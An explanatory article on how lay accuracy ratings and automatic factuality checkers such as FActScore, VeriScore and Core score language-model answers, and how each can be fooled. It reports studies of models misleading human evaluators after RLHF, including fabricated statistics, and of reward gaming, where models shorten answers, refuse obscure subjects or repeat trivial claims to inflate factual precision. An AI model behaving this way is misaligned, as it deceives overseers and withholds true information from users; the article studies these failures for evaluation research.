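# Replacing lay accuracy ratings with automatic factuality checks based on evidence

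## What lay accuracy ratings and automatic factuality checks are

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting it piece by piece, and it can produce a false statement as fluently as a true one. Developers call such false statements hallucinations. To count them, or to train a model to make fewer, developers need a way to judge the accuracy of its answers. They have often used lay raters, people without special training in the subject or in fact-checking, who read an answer and decide whether it is accurate. A lay accuracy rating is a lay rater's judgment of a whole answer, a sentence or a single claim.

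An automatic factuality checker ("checker") does the same job with software. It breaks the answer into claims, looks up evidence for each one, usually on the web, and has a language model judge whether the claim and evidence agree. Checkers are appealing largely because checking long answers by hand is slow and expensive. But raters and checkers often use different rules for what counts as accurate, so replacing one with the other can change the verdict even when both apply their rules correctly.

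### How ratings become a training signal

Ratings reach a model mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the procedure in three steps. First, a developer starts with a language model that can already follow users' questions. Second, people compare answers, and the developer uses their preferences to train a reward model, which predicts how much people would like a given answer. Third, the language model writes new answers, the reward model gives each one a score, called the reward, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

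OpenAI's InstructGPT is an early example. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, a ranking of nine contains 36, and the reward model learned from the pairs. For a prompt x, a preferred answer y₁ and a less preferred answer y₂, training makes this quantity as small as possible on average:

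−log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

Here r is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The gap between two answers' scores determines the probability that a labeller prefers one to the other. A gap of zero means an even chance, and a gap of 2 means about an 88 per cent chance that the labeller prefers the higher-scoring answer.

That formula has no term for truth. If labellers prefer a false answer, it gets the higher reward, and Lambert describes the reward as at best a proxy. How much accuracy affects the reward depends on what labellers look for and what they can spot. The InstructGPT labellers put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness when producing the training data. Ouyang and colleagues had them put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. Labellers could also tick a yes/no box for hallucination,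 but the reward model learned from the rankings. The researchers screened labellers on how they handled sensitive content and whether they ranked answers as the researchers did, but not on their skill at fact-checking.

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that also includes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The latter suits tasks like mathematics and coding, where a program can check whether an answer is right. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a paper from Meta, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) argue that long factual answers fit neither method well, because human verification costs too much and no program can reliably determine their accuracy. Using an automatic factuality checker as the reward is an attempt to approximate a verifiable reward for these answers.

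### What a rater has to decide

The instructions for InstructGPT's final evaluations defined a truthful output as one that contains accurate information and does not mislead the user. One example was that the output should not state that Hillary Clinton has served time in prison. Neither the definition nor the example explains how labellers should establish whether an output is truthful when they have never heard of its subject.

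For the Google DeepMind paper *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues recruited raters through Prolific, an online pool of study participants, and filtered them for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking. Each rater judged single sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's chatbot, and could research them online. Raters could label a sentence "accurate", "inaccurate", "unsupported" or "disputed", mark it as having no factual claim, or say that they couldn't confidently assess it.

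Under the rating rules, a claim counted as accurate if no reputable evidence contradicted it, and an opinion or recommendation counted as accurate if it was reasonable and widely held. A rater who searched and found no evidence either way could defend answering "accurate" under the first rule, or "unsupported", which was also an answer option. When scoring the raters, Jain and colleagues merged "unsupported" and "disputed" into "inaccurate", so two defensible answers to the same sentence could be scored as opposites.

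### Seeming right, belief, support and truth

The word "accurate" can cover four different things, and studies don't all measure the same one.

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind system that backs each answer with a verbatim quote from a document. Raters were asked whether an answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply in a conversation, and an answer can be plausible in this sense but wrong.

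Belief goes further, because the rater takes the claim to be true. But a rater's belief can change for reasons that have little to do with evidence, such as assertive wording.

Support is a relation between a claim and a document. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) test whether a source P supports a statement s by asking whether a generic hearer would agree that "According to P, s". They deliberately avoid absolute judgements of factuality and assess the quality of the source separately. The GopherCite test mixed support with the rater's own beliefs. Raters judged whether the quote was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true, and had to answer no "if you happen to know the answer is false".

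A claim can be false even when a document supports it. Raters found GopherCite's best answers both plausible and supported 80 per cent of the time on a filtered set of fact-seeking questions, but its answers rarely counted as truthful on TruthfulQA, an adversarial set of questions. Menick and colleagues explain that "supported" does not distinguish well between what a document contains, possibly about a fictional world, and what is true.

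Roughly, a lay accuracy rating measures whether the rater believes a claim, while an automatic check measures whether evidence supports it. Developers mostly care whether the claim is true, and use one or the other to estimate that.

### A checker's four steps, on five claims

Suppose somebody asks a chatbot about the Marlow Street library, an invented building in an invented town, and gets this answer:

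> The Marlow Street library opened in 1911. Its architect was Edith Crane. It is the loveliest building in town. It closed for two years after a flood in 1953. The first librarian kept a canary at the front desk.

The checker first splits the answer into atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information and can be checked on their own. Every sentence in this answer holds one claim, but the checker has to replace "its architect" with "the architect of the Marlow Street library" so that the claim makes sense alone.

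Checkers handle opinions differently. Some extract everything, while the checker in *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) keeps only claims that evidence could plausibly prove true or false. *VeriFastScore* (2025), which describes a faster version, lists the exclusions: personal experiences, subjective opinions, hypotheticals, suggestions, advice and instructions. That rule excludes "the loveliest building in town".

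VeriScore then sends each remaining claim to Google as a search query and keeps up to ten results, each with a title, link and snippet. A language model compares the claim with these results and returns a verdict. The claim is supported if the evidence backs every part of it, and contradicted if the evidence goes against at least one part. If the results neither support nor contradict some part, or disagree about it, the verdict is "not enough information" ("inconclusive" in VeriScore's terms).

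The table shows what happens to each of the five claims. Its last column shows how a lay rater would judge them using the same pages and applying the two DeepMind rules exactly as written.

| Claim | What the search finds | In fact | Checker | Lay rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened in 1911 | The town's history page gives 1911 | True | Supported | Accurate |
| Edith Crane was the architect | A local website credits Crane | False: her business partner designed it | Supported | Accurate |
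| Loveliest building in town | No search | An opinion | Left out | Accurate, if the view is reasonable and widely held |
| Closed for two years after the 1953 flood | A newspaper archive has it reopening within six months | False | Contradicted | Inaccurate |
| The first librarian kept a canary | Nothing | True: her family remembers it | Not enough information | Accurate |

Last, the checker calculates factual precision, which is the share of checked claims that it judges supported. Here that is 2 out of 4, or 50 per cent. A checker that kept the opinion and found no support for it would report 2 out of 5, or 40 per cent. The rater passes four sentences out of five. The gap between rater and checker comes entirely from how they treat opinions and claims that the sources don't cover, not from a difference in skill.

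The 50 per cent also matches the share of the four factual claims that are true, but only because two errors happen to cancel. The checker gives credit for the false claim about the architect and none for the true claim about the canary.

"Hallucination rate" is even more ambiguous. The library answer has a rate of 25 per cent if only contradicted claims count as hallucinations, and 50 per cent if all claims without support count. Chen and colleagues use the broader definition, and report the same figure as both a fall in hallucination rate and a gain in factual precision.

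The difference is large in practice, because contradiction is rare. Song and colleagues had three people judge 320 claims from model answers against search results. The judges found 176 supported (55 per cent), 9 contradicted and 135 inconclusive. Some of the inconclusive claims were too vague to check; others included a part that no result mentioned, or a connection between parts that no result confirmed. Because so few claims were contradicted, the researchers merged the last two groups into a single "unsupported" category, and about 94 per cent of the claims in it were inconclusive. Some of those were presumably false, but the label alone doesn't show which.

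VeriScore's final score also depends on how many supported claims an answer contains, so a single safe sentence doesn't outscore a full reply. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its primary metric, with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

### Four ways to arrange people and checkers

A developer can use people, software, or a combination of the two. Jain and colleagues tried four distinct arrangements on the same kind of task.

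When a developer relies on lay raters alone, people judge each sentence's accuracy without help from an AI system. They may still search the web, and the developer can combine several ratings of the same sentence by majority vote.

Raters with an AI assistant also give the verdict themselves, but they see material from a model alongside the sentence. This material might be search results, selected quotes, a chain of reasoning, a proposed verdict, or a critique (a written note that points out a flaw in the answer). The risk is over-reliance, which means that raters follow the assistant's wrong verdict when they would have judged better alone.

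When routing by confidence, the developer accepts the checker's verdict if the checker is confident and asks people otherwise. Jain and colleagues measured confidence by running their checker 50 times on each sentence, discarding badly formatted runs, and taking the share of the rest that agreed with the majority. If 27 out of 30 usable runs come out "accurate", confidence is 90 per cent. Routing only helps if confidence tracks how often the checker is right, and it offers little protection against a bad source. The claim about Edith Crane would probably be accepted without human review, because the one page that mentions the architect supports it.

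When the checker is used alone, nobody reviews the individual answer, but people are still involved earlier in the process. The DeepMind checker learned from demonstrations by human fact-checkers. Researchers score raters and checkers against reference labels, the verdicts they treat as correct, which came from majority votes among people specifically trained in fact-verification.

### Measuring a model and training it

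Any of these arrangements can be used to measure a model or to train one, and the same flaw causes different problems in each case. Measurement doesn't change the model. A checker that fails to credit true claims because they are unrecorded will score models somewhat too low, but if it does so about equally for every model, their ranking may not change.

In training, the checker's verdicts become the reward, and the model changes in whatever way raises it. If the model answers the question about the library with only "The Marlow Street library opened in 1911", its factual precision is 100 per cent. Naming the wrong architect doesn't lower the reward, but mentioning the canary does, so the model learns to leave the canary out.

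When Chen and colleagues rewarded factuality alone, the model learned to write much shorter and less detailed answers. Adding a reward for detail can lead the model to pad its answers with correct facts about something else. Their reward therefore combines factual precision with detail and relevance.

They also needed a faster checker, because training requires scoring answers as the model writes them. The original VeriScore took about two minutes per answer, and their version takes under five seconds. They used the fast version for training and kept the original for the final evaluation, partly to show that the model had not just adapted to one checker. They call this partial evidence, which seems about right, because both versions extract claims, search the web and compare in the same way. If a web page named the wrong architect for a building, both would accept the error, and a model that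 repeated it would get a higher training reward and a higher test score.

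## How well lay people judge accuracy, alone and in groups

An automatic checker makes mistakes when its sources are wrong. Lay raters can make mistakes for the same reason, but the way an answer is written can also mislead them, even when a quick search would find the facts.

### Confident answers hide their errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested whether people miss more errors in answers that sound confident. They had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions, and added an instruction to some requests. One instruction was to answer authoritatively and persuasively, as if the model knew the topic very well. Another was to be cautious and uncertain, as if the topic were unfamiliar. A third was to use simple words, as if writing for a child, and a fourth was to use technical language,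 as an expert would.

Crowdworkers from Prolific, who couldn't see these instructions, marked which answers contained factual errors. Their guidelines were to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then marked 300 answers to estimate how many errors there were. The table shows the share of answers each group marked as factually wrong.

| Extra instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
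|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers caught at most about one in eleven of the wrong answers when the model was assertive, one in five when it had no extra instruction, and a little over half when it was cautious. These upper bounds assume that every answer they marked as wrong was wrong. Complex language didn't have the same effect as assertiveness, since crowdworkers marked about as many errors in complex answers as in simple ones.

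The figures in the researchers' column are rough. The 300 answers were spread over five conditions, about 60 in each, so the difference between 20.3 and 24.6 per cent is only two or three answers, too few to conclude that assertive answers contain more errors. The researchers also knew what they were testing for, and they acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased. But neither the small samples nor the possible bias could plausibly explain an elevenfold gap.

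The cautious condition is harder to interpret. Caution raised the share of refusals from 3.5 to 24 per cent, and although the researchers excluded refusals, the remaining answers tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims. The crowdworkers may have performed better partly because they had less to check.

Raters also let their general impression of an answer affect their judgement of its facts. As an attention check, the researchers showed some answers next to a request they didn't belong to. Raters marked more factual errors in these mismatched answers, even though the guidelines asked them to judge facts regardless of the request.

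### Overall scores give factual errors little weight

Developers often collect a single overall score rather than a list of errors. To see what such a score captures, Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowdworkers mark 900 answers for ten types of error and another group rate the same answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. They then used a lasso regression, a linear regression that drops predictors that add little, to estimate how much each type of error lowered the score.

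Refusing a reasonable request lowered an answer's score the most. Factual errors and misstatements of the request also lowered it, but by much less. These estimates cover only errors that the other group of crowdworkers noticed, and an error that nobody noticed presumably had no effect on the score. Raters also agreed less with each other about factual errors than about anything else (0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.94 for refusals).

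Raters gave higher overall quality scores to answers that sounded more assertive, with a correlation of 0.68. Training on such scores could therefore make a model more assertive, but there is little evidence that it does. At the same quality score, Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Command 52B, which Cohere fine-tuned on preference scores without reinforcement learning. The two models also differ in size and training data, and the researchers call the comparison preliminary.

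### Training on approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models with RLHF and had people judge the models' answers from before and after training.

In the reading task, a model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its answer. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers through Upwork, a freelancing site, and gave them three minutes per question. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), far too much to read in that time. In the programming task, ten computing and engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

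The reading task used two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. In the programming task, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for the problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
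|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. An error rate of 58.5 per cent on a two-way choice is worse than chance. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the models' training, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after it (558 seconds against 540), so carelessness doesn't explain the errors. The models made up evidence both before and after training, but did so more convincingly afterwards. One evaluator agreed with a wrong answer because of its fabricated statistics.

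The training setup had serious flaws, however. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found from the code that neither reward model in the reading task ever saw the passage, so both could judge only whether an argument sounded right. The code also cut passages so short during training that, in about 86 to 88 per cent of cases, the model being trained lacked the information to work out the answer.

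In a rerun of the Chatbot Arena version with full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas it had stayed near 50 in the original. With the passages cut again but the other changes kept, the model learned little beyond guessing. According to the critique, the original paper's lead author defended leaving out the passage by saying that human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the full text either.

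Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study or rerun the other two settings. Their criticism doesn't affect the measurements of the evaluators, which showed that people with little time accepted more wrong answers after training had pushed a model towards sounding right. But the criticism badly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect, because a competent developer would give the model and the reward model the text they need.

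### Crowds compared with fact-checkers

The evidence so far suggests that individual lay raters judge accuracy poorly. But a developer can average the ratings of many people, and some of the best evidence for lay judgement comes from doing this. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) used 207 news articles from a set provided by Facebook, whose software had picked them out as widely shared, potentially false, or about civic or health topics. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article for up to half an hour. The lay raters were 1,128 Americans from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who each rated the accuracy of 20 articles from the headline and opening alone. The researchers combined the ratings within groups that had equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans.

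The three fact-checkers all gave the same verdict on only 49.3 per cent of articles, and their accuracy scores had an average correlation of 0.62 with each other. When lay raters knew who had published the article, the average score from eight of them had a correlation of 0.58 with the average fact-checker score, which is not significantly lower than the correlation between fact-checkers. With 22 raters the correlation was 0.66, which is significantly higher.

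That comparison makes the crowd look somewhat better than it is, because the average of three fact-checkers' ratings is less noisy than any one fact-checker's. If a fourth fact-checker agreed with the other three as closely as they agree with each other, the expected correlation between the fourth's ratings and the average of the three would be 3 × 0.62 / √(3 + 6 × 0.62), or about 0.72. By this standard, 22 lay raters do almost as well as one professional.

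Allen and colleagues also tested whether the crowd could tell true articles from the rest. Given one article that most fact-checkers called true and one that they didn't, a crowd of 26 rated the true one higher 86 per cent of the time. The crowd did better when all three fact-checkers agreed. Individual raters often got articles wrong even when the crowd did well. Each rating took about 36 seconds, so ten ratings of an article cost about 90 cents.

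Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021) reported less encouraging results in *Moderating with the Mob*. They had fact-checkers and ordinary Americans judge 135 popular articles from low-quality news sites within 72 hours of publication. A fact-checker matched the most common verdict among the other fact-checkers 72.8 per cent of the time. Crowds using simple voting rules stayed below 63 per cent, or reached 64 per cent when limited to people with high political knowledge. The best machine-learning methods for combining votes reached 68 per cent, compared with 69.4 per cent for fact-checkers on the same articles.

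In *A Modest Ox*, Sanderson and Tucker (2021) suggest three reasons for the difference. Their study used only low-quality sources, while the Facebook set also included mainstream ones, which people seem to judge better. Many of the Facebook articles were months or years old, so the facts were well established by the time people rated the articles. Finally, the raters in Sanderson and Tucker's study received the full article, not just the headline and opening.

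Neither study used chatbot answers, and crowds may do better or worse on those. Most questions that people ask a chatbot concern facts already on record, which should help the crowd. But a headline usually makes one claim, while a long answer can contain one false claim among many true ones, and finding that false claim is harder than judging which of two headlines is more believable.

### When averaging helps

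Averaging works well when raters make different mistakes, because the mistakes tend to cancel, but badly when something about the answer misleads everyone in the same way.

If each rater independently has a 70 per cent chance of catching a false claim, a majority is more likely to catch it as more raters vote. But if the claim has a misleading cue, such as a confident tone or an invented statistic, that reduces each rater's chance to 30 per cent, adding raters makes a majority less likely to catch it, because each rater is more likely to be wrong than right. The last column shows the results if one false claim in five has such a cue.

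| Raters | Caught, no cue | Caught, misleading cue | Caught overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 62% |
| 5 | 84% | 16% | 70% |
| 11 | 92% | 8% | 75% |
| 25 | 98% | 2% | 79% |

The overall figure can never go above 80 per cent, however many raters the developer hires. Large crowds also produce large majorities, so the remaining errors will look settled.

Scores on a scale run into the same limit. If each score has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two raters have correlation ρ, the average of n scores has an error variance of:

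σ² ( ρ + (1 − ρ)/n )

Adding raters shrinks only the second term. With a correlation of 0.2, 25 raters are equivalent to about four independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only five.

This helps explain why lay judgement looks so much worse in some studies than in others. Allen and colleagues balanced their crowds politically, so partisan errors in opposite directions could cancel. Choosing only raters with more political knowledge, or only those more inclined to reflect, didn't significantly improve a crowd of 26, but it roughly halved the number of people needed to match the fact-checkers' agreement with each other.

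In contrast, confident wording pushes raters in the same direction, towards approval. Hosking and colleagues combined four ratings per answer in their first experiment and used a similar setup to test assertiveness, so their results already reflect some averaging. If most raters missed the errors, adding more raters wouldn't have helped under majority rule. A developer could instead send an answer for review whenever any rater objects, which would catch more errors but also raise more false alarms.

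### Agreement across political divides

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, is designed to correct for one kind of shared error. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful.

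The system doesn't need to ask anyone about their politics. It fits a statistical model to past ratings, which predicts each rating as a sum of four parts:

average rating + rater's leniency + note's score + (rater's factor × note's factor)

The rater's factor captures which notes that person tends to like. It closely follows political leaning, with negative values on the left and positive on the right (Li and Bakker, 2026, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*).

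Suppose the average rating is 0.5, raters on the left have a factor of −1, and raters on the right have a factor of +1. If everyone on the left rates a note 1 and everyone on the right rates it 0, a note factor of −0.5 fits both ratings, and the note's score stays at zero. If both sides rate it 1, the note factor can't fit both ratings, because it raises one side's prediction and lowers the other's, so the note's score has to rise to 0.5. A note appears publicly once its score passes a threshold.

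This removes a bias that only one political side has, but not one that both sides share. For example, a plausible but invented statistic on a non-political subject might convince everyone, and the model would treat their agreement as a sign of quality.

Matthew Allen and others (2024) examined notes on X about COVID-19 vaccines and found that 97 per cent were entirely accurate. There are plenty of authoritative sources on vaccines, though, and volunteers wrote those notes before X let AI systems propose any.

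### Notes written by AI and rated by people

X opened Community Notes to AI writers in September 2025, but people's ratings still determine which notes appear. Earlier research, including work by De and others (2025) on merging several notes into one, had tested AI-written notes only with recruited participants or expert reviewers.

Li and Bakker built an AI note writer and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It searched the web and X, decided whether there was enough evidence for a note, and published 1,614 notes, which X labelled as AI-written. Li and Bakker used 108,169 ratings to compare these with 1,332 human notes on the same posts.

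Judged by what X displayed, AI writers did worse than humans, with 13.07 per cent of their notes earning "helpful" status compared with 18.02 per cent of human notes. But AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually came later. The median AI note received 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the median human note, and the scoring system pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero.

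Individual ratings were higher for the AI notes, by about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1 among raters near the political centre. This advantage shrank towards both political extremes, and faster on the right. When the researchers recalculated scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes still scored slightly higher (0.21 against 0.18). Raters tended to describe the AI notes as more neutral and better sourced.

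These results all measure helpfulness. Li and Bakker didn't have fact-checkers verify the notes, so the results don't show that the AI notes were more accurate. Neutral wording may have persuaded raters, as confident wording did in the earlier experiments, although good sources at least give raters something to check.

AI writers now operate on a much larger scale. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that one system, the Community Writer, produced 52 per cent of the notes rated helpful in June 2026, while using 22 per cent of all ratings. These figures come from the team that runs Community Notes and built the writer. Among posts with a helpful note, 42 per cent had only AI-written notes. The team takes this as a sign that people saw no need for an alternative, but it could also mean that nobody else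 looked into the post.

*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes a feature X introduced in February 2026, in which X's chatbot Grok drafts a note and then revises it in response to contributors' ratings and written suggestions.

The Community Writer depends on lay approval at almost every stage. One of its two writing models was trained on notes that people had found helpful. Another model predicts whether raters will like a draft and rejects it if they probably won't, and a third deletes published notes that get poor early ratings, sometimes after only three. For posts with images or video, the system also checks evidence by using a model to compare screenshots of the post with the cited pages. But Miller and colleagues judge the writer by helpful ratings, views, speed and the number of ratings it uses, and report no measure of its notes' accuracy. A false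 note that appealed to both political sides could do well on all of these measures.

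## FActScore and its successors: scoring long answers claim by claim

Helpfulness ratings and view counts don't measure how much of a text is true. That requires checking its claims, often in units smaller than a sentence. When ChatGPT wrote biographies in 2023, its average sentence contained 4.4 pieces of information, and about 40 per cent of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) reported these figures and introduced the claim-by-claim method that most later checkers follow.

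### Biographies checked against Wikipedia

Min and colleagues used biographies because they consist mostly of specific, objective claims, and English Wikipedia because it covers people well. They chose 183 people with Wikipedia pages, from the very famous to the very obscure, and requested a biography of each from OpenAI's InstructGPT and ChatGPT and from Perplexity AI, which searches the web before it answers.

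InstructGPT split the biographies into claims, and human annotators corrected the result. A second group of annotators then labelled each claim "supported", "not supported" or "irrelevant". These annotators were freelancers from Upwork who listed fact-checking as their expertise and had passed a two-hour test, rather than lay raters. Checking one biography cost about four dollars.

Two annotators labelled the same claims for a tenth of the data and agreed on 88 to 96 per cent of them, depending on the system. Most disagreements were about what counts as support. For example, Wikipedia's article on Gerhard Fischer is titled "Gerhard Fischer (inventor)", but the metal detector he is known for already existed in an earlier form. Annotators could reasonably disagree about whether Wikipedia supports calling him an inventor.

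### The formula, and what happens to refusals

For an answer y and a source C, the score of a single answer is:

f(y) = (number of claims in y that C supports) / (number of claims in y)

A model's FActScore is the average of this over the requests that it answers:

FActScore = E[ f(y) | the model responds ]

Here E means the average, and the condition after the bar excludes refusals, so they don't count as zero. The table shows how the annotators' labels produce each system's score.

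| System | Supported | Not supported | Irrelevant | Refused | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.3% | 43.2% | 14.0% | 0.5% | 42.5% |
| ChatGPT | 50.0% | 27.5% | 8.3% | 14.2% | 58.3% |
| Perplexity AI | 64.9% | 11.1% | 14.8% | 9.3% | 71.5% |

ChatGPT refused 14.2 per cent of requests and scored 58.3 per cent on the rest. If refusals counted as zero, it would score 50 per cent. Its score fell from 80 per cent for the people mentioned most often in training data to 16 per cent for the rarest, so refusing to write about the rarest group would raise its overall score the most, without any improvement in its other answers.

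Irrelevant claims stay in the denominator, and Perplexity AI lost more points to them than to unsupported claims. Some were details that depended on an earlier unsupported claim. If a biography wrongly says an actress appeared in a television show, a further claim describing it as a television show counts as irrelevant. Others were about a different person, because the system had copied from the wrong search result. Perplexity AI would score about 85 per cent without the irrelevant claims, so its actual score of 71.5 per cent doesn't mean that 28.5 per cent of its claims were false.

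The formula also gives every claim the same weight and doesn't account for the number of claims, which favours short answers. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths. Precision fell from about 94.5 per cent at 100 words to 90.5 per cent at 500. They tested whether early mistakes caused later ones and found only a weak effect on the next claim or so. Precision fell mainly because the model ran out of facts it could state reliably and moved on to ones it was less reliable on. Min and colleagues recommend publishing the refusal rate and the average number of claims alongside the score, which would at least let readers see when a model gives short answers or refuses often.

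### What the "less than 2%" error rate measures

Min and colleagues built an automatic estimator to avoid paying fact-checkers for every new model. InstructGPT splits each answer into claims, which are not corrected by humans. For each claim, a retrieval system picks five passages from the person's Wikipedia page, and a language model uses them to label the claim "True" or "False".

One version adds a word test, in which a second model hides each word of the claim in turn and estimates how likely that word is. The estimator accepts the claim only if it passes both tests. This can catch errors that come from a language model's prior assumptions. For example, a small Llama model accepted the claim that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, apparently because of his name, even though it was given passages from Wikipedia. The word test rejected the claim because of a passage that called him a Canadian architect.

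The paper's main result is that the estimator has an error rate of less than 2 per cent, where the error rate is the gap between the estimated FActScore and the one from human fact-checkers. The table compares the scores, with a coin flip for reference.

| Who or what judges the claims | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | Perplexity AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human fact-checkers | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
| Llama with passages and word test | 41.1 | 58.7 | 61.6 |
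| ChatGPT with passages | 47.6 | 65.1 | 72.3 |
| Llama with passages | 56.6 | 75.4 | 71.6 |
| Coin flip | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

No single estimator in the table stays within two points of the fact-checkers' scores for all three systems. The two-point figure holds only if one picks the best estimator for each system, and a developer testing a new model has no human score to show which is best. Min and colleagues suggest running the first two estimators in the table and checking how well their results correlate.

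The other problem is that a score can be correct even when many of the verdicts behind it are wrong. Suppose 60 of 100 claims are true, and the checker rejects 10 of the true claims and accepts 10 of the false ones. It still reports the correct score of 60%, although 20 of its verdicts are wrong.

| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| False claims | 10 | 30 | 40 |
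| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The checker accepts 60 claims, so it reports a precision of 60 per cent, which is correct. But only 80 of its verdicts are right. The two kinds of mistake cancel in the score and add up in the verdicts:

error in the score = (false claims accepted − true claims rejected) / all claims

share of wrong verdicts = (false claims accepted + true claims rejected) / all claims

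The first measure can be misleading because it can rank a coin flip above a working checker. On InstructGPT's biographies, the coin flip in the earlier table missed the human score by 7.5 points, while Llama with passages missed it by 14.1.

In an appendix, Min and colleagues also report F1, which measures how well the checker judges individual claims. It combines the share of unsupported claims that the checker finds with the share of its rejections that are correct. In the worked example, both shares are 30 out of 40, so F1 is 75 per cent. On InstructGPT's biographies, Llama with passages scores 78.7, compared with 52.2 for the coin.

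On ChatGPT's biographies, Llama with the word test missed the human score by 0.4 points, but its F1 was 70.5. It rejected about as many claims as the fact-checkers did, around 42 per cent, so that F1 roughly implies that it accepted three in ten unsupported claims and wrongly rejected a similar number of supported ones. About a quarter of all its verdicts would then be wrong. ChatGPT with passages did better on individual claims, with an F1 of 80.2, but missed the human score by 6.8 points because most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported claims.

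Errors that cancel out may do little harm when the goal is to rank models. The two recommended estimators put the three systems in the right order, and their scores for 12 models and a set of human-written biographies had a correlation of 0.99 with each other. They required no human labour, while checking those 6,500 biographies by hand would have cost about $26,000. But a checker that gets a quarter of its verdicts wrong is much less useful for flagging errors to a reader or rewarding a model claim by claim.

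The errors also cancel only for a particular mix of true and false claims. The checker in the example rejects one in six true claims and accepts one in four false ones. With the same error rates on a better model, with 90 true claims out of 100, it would reject 15 true claims and accept two or three false ones, giving a score of about 78 per cent instead of 90. This may partly explain why Llama with the word test was nearly exact for ChatGPT but about 10 points too low for the more accurate Perplexity AI. Models have become more accurate since 2023, so wrongly rejected claims probably matter more now.

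### Raising precision with trivial claims

Even a checker that judged every claim correctly would be easy to exploit. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that is asked for a biography of Joe Biden and repeats "Biden is a human" ten times. All ten claims are true, so factual precision is 100 per cent. A model can also inflate its score less obviously, by paraphrasing one safe fact or listing facts that are true of almost anyone. The researchers trained models to write such text, and these could score above 80 per cent while conveying almost no knowledge.

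Core is a filter that sits between the splitting step and the checking step. It keeps a subset of the claims, and only those count towards the score. To choose the subset, it solves a small optimisation problem. Each claim i has a weight wᵢ, and a variable xᵢ that is 1 if Core keeps the claim and 0 if it drops it. Core makes this sum as large as possible:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The main constraint prevents Core from keeping two claims if either logically implies the other (xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1). Core can therefore keep at most one of ten copies of "Biden is a human". Another constraint requires a set share of the kept claims to follow from the sentences they came from, because the splitting step sometimes distorts them.

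The weights deal with triviality. The user, or a language model, first lists statements that are nearly always true in the subject area, such as "Biden is a person", "Biden exists" and "Biden is famous". The weight of a claim c is then:

w(c) = −log P(c | h)

P is the probability that c is true given a listed statement h, and Core uses the h that makes c most likely. "Biden is a human" is almost certain if Biden is a person, so P is close to 1 and the weight is close to 0. A more specific claim with a probability of 0.05 would have a weight of about 3. Core can subtract a small amount from every weight, which makes the weights of trivial claims negative, so it drops even the last copy of "Biden is a human".

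The weights also prevent a form of hedging. Without them, a model that doesn't know how a coin landed could claim both heads and tails and get credit for whichever is right. Core tends to keep the combined claim, which is false, instead of the two separate ones.

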